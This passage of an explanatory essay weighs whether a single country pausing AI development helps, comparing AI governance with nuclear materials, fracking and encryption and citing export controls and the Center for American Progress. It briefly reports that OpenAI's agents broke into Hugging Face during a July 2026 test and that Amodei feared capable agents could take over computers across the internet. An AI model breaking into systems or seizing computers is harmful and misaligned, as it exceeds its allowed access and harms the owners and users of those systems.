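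Anyone with a trained model's weights can copy it, which nobody could do with a reactor or an insulin plant. Customers in a country that paused could download Chinese open models immediately, without waiting for foreign products to arrive. The United States has already imposed some one-sided limits of this kind. According to the Center for American Progress, export controls took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks in 2026, while Chinese open models remained exempt from the government's unpublished rules. Some customers who switched during those weeks may not have switched back, but nobody seems to have counted them.

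Training the most advanced models still takes enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make. Vermeer compares the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that governments control physical things far more successfully than software or knowledge. He suggests that international controls like those on nuclear materials could suit AI if it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Frontier training roughly fits that description today, but it would fit less well if better methods let developers train equally dangerous models on ordinary computers.

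The greatest difference may be who suffers the harm. England's fracking moratorium protects local people from earthquakes wherever Britain gets its gas. A country that stops building dangerous AI still faces the danger from AI that others build, because an uncontrolled system could attack computers anywhere. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Amodei feared that more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Nuclear accidents also cross borders, which is why Austrians campaigned against a Czech reactor, but the worst damage usually stays fairly close to the reactor.

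A country pausing alone would therefore get most of its safety from the worldwide delay and from whatever it learned during the pause. Those findings would be worth sharing freely. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from publishing its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer.
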